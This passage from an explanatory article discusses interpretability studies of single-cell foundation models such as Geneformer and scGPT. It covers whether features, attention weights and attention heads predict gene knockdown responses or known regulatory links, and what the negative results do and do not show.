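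These failures are partly evidence against the way links are translated into gene pairs. A single link produces 100 pairs, and a link between DNA repair and cell division could be correct even if not every repair gene controls every division gene.

Whether a feature has a label seems to be largely unrelated to how many other features it affects. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov traced all 4,065 sufficiently active features in layer 5. Of the 20 with the most links, eight (40%) had no label, compared with 46% of all the traced features. A study restricted to labelled features would have missed those eight. The 30 well-labelled features from the first study had an average of 191 links to the next layer, compared with 171 for all features, and 62 links to the last layer, compared with 63.

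### Attention and the genes that respond most

Many researchers look for regulation in the attention weights between genes. *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, *BMC Genomics*, July 2026) tested whether these weights predict which genes respond to a knockdown.

For each of 280 knockdowns in K562 cells, the test ranked the other genes by Geneformer's attention between them and the knocked-down gene. This ranking had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for ranking by simple correlation between the genes' activity and 0.881 for ranking by how much each gene's activity varied. The last ranking used neither the model nor the identity of the knocked-down gene.

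Variance scores so well because highly variable genes are more likely to show a detectable change after any knockdown. It ranks genes the same way whichever gene is knocked down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. A combination of variance, average activity and the share of cells in which a gene is not detected reached 0.895, and adding attention lowered this by 0.0004. In a second cell type, attention scored higher than correlation, at 0.748 against 0.658, but adding it to the gene-level measures improved the score by only 0.0001.

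To check that the method could detect regulation, Kendiukhov simulated 300 genes with known links. Adding scores for pairs of genes raised the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52, so the method can detect regulation under those conditions. However, the simulation gave all the genes the same variance, which removed the strongest competing predictor. It doesn't show that the method would detect a weak regulatory signal when gene-level measures already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

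The other main experiment removed attention heads, the separate units that compute attention within each layer. Removing the 50 heads that best recovered TRRUST links left the knockdown score almost unchanged, at 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. *Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* concludes that the heads most aligned with known regulation are the least necessary to the model.

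A simpler explanation is that the experiment may have kept measuring attention in layer 13, which gives the unmodified score of 0.704. If so, removing anything from a later layer couldn't change the result, because information flows only forwards. This would explain why removing all the heads in layer 14 gave exactly the original score. The match with TRRUST is strongest around layer 15, so many of the removed "regulatory" heads may also have come too late to affect the score, whereas most random heads would come earlier. Removing the regulatory heads also changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing random ones, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the heads barely matter to the model.

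A similar experiment on scGPT removed 20 heads and measured how well attention still recovered TRRUST links. Removing the heads that best matched TRRUST did less damage than removing random ones in immune and kidney cells and more in brain cells, but all the differences were within the noise. So the match with TRRUST didn't identify heads that were especially important or unimportant there.

In a February preprint, Kendiukhov suggested that Geneformer's training puts no recoverable regulatory structure into its attention. The July version limits the negative conclusion to predicting knockdown responses and reports that attention does recover known regulatory links. For nine transcription factors with enough known targets, late-layer attention ranked the targets above other genes with an average AUROC of 0.65 to 0.67.

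About 97% of the TRRUST signal remained after Kendiukhov adjusted for how closely the two genes' activity was correlated. But in K562 cells, about 76% disappeared after an adjustment for general properties of each gene's expression. "Co-expression" may therefore be the wrong name for much of what attention captures. Some of it seems to reflect which genes are active and variable, regardless of their partners.

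### How far the negative results reach

The most obvious defence of the features is that TRRUST is incomplete. Suppose a feature's top 20 genes include five real targets of a transcription factor, but TRRUST lists only one in five real targets. The test would find one on average, and often none. TRRUST also combines evidence from many cell types, and a factor may regulate a gene in liver cells but not in K562. The 6.2% could therefore be too low.

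But incompleteness can't explain the weak results from circuit tracing, because those came from comparing predictions directly with measured knockdowns. The attention study made the same comparison and found that pairs of genes added nothing to simple gene-level measures.

As in the simulated networks, a gene that responds strongly to a knockdown isn't necessarily a direct target. Kendiukhov adds that feedback can hide a real link, for instance if another regulator compensates when the first one becomes less active. A knockdown is therefore a good test of what will happen to the cell, but a less direct test of whether one gene regulates another.

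Many labels don't describe the effect of an intervention. The label "mitotic spindle" means that a feature responds to genes involved in building the spindle, and it can be correct even if the feature is useless for predicting the effect of a knockdown. A biologist could use the label to find dividing cells or to suggest a role for an unlabelled gene that activates the same feature. But someone looking for a drug target needs to know which gene to silence and how that will affect the others, and the label doesn't provide this information.
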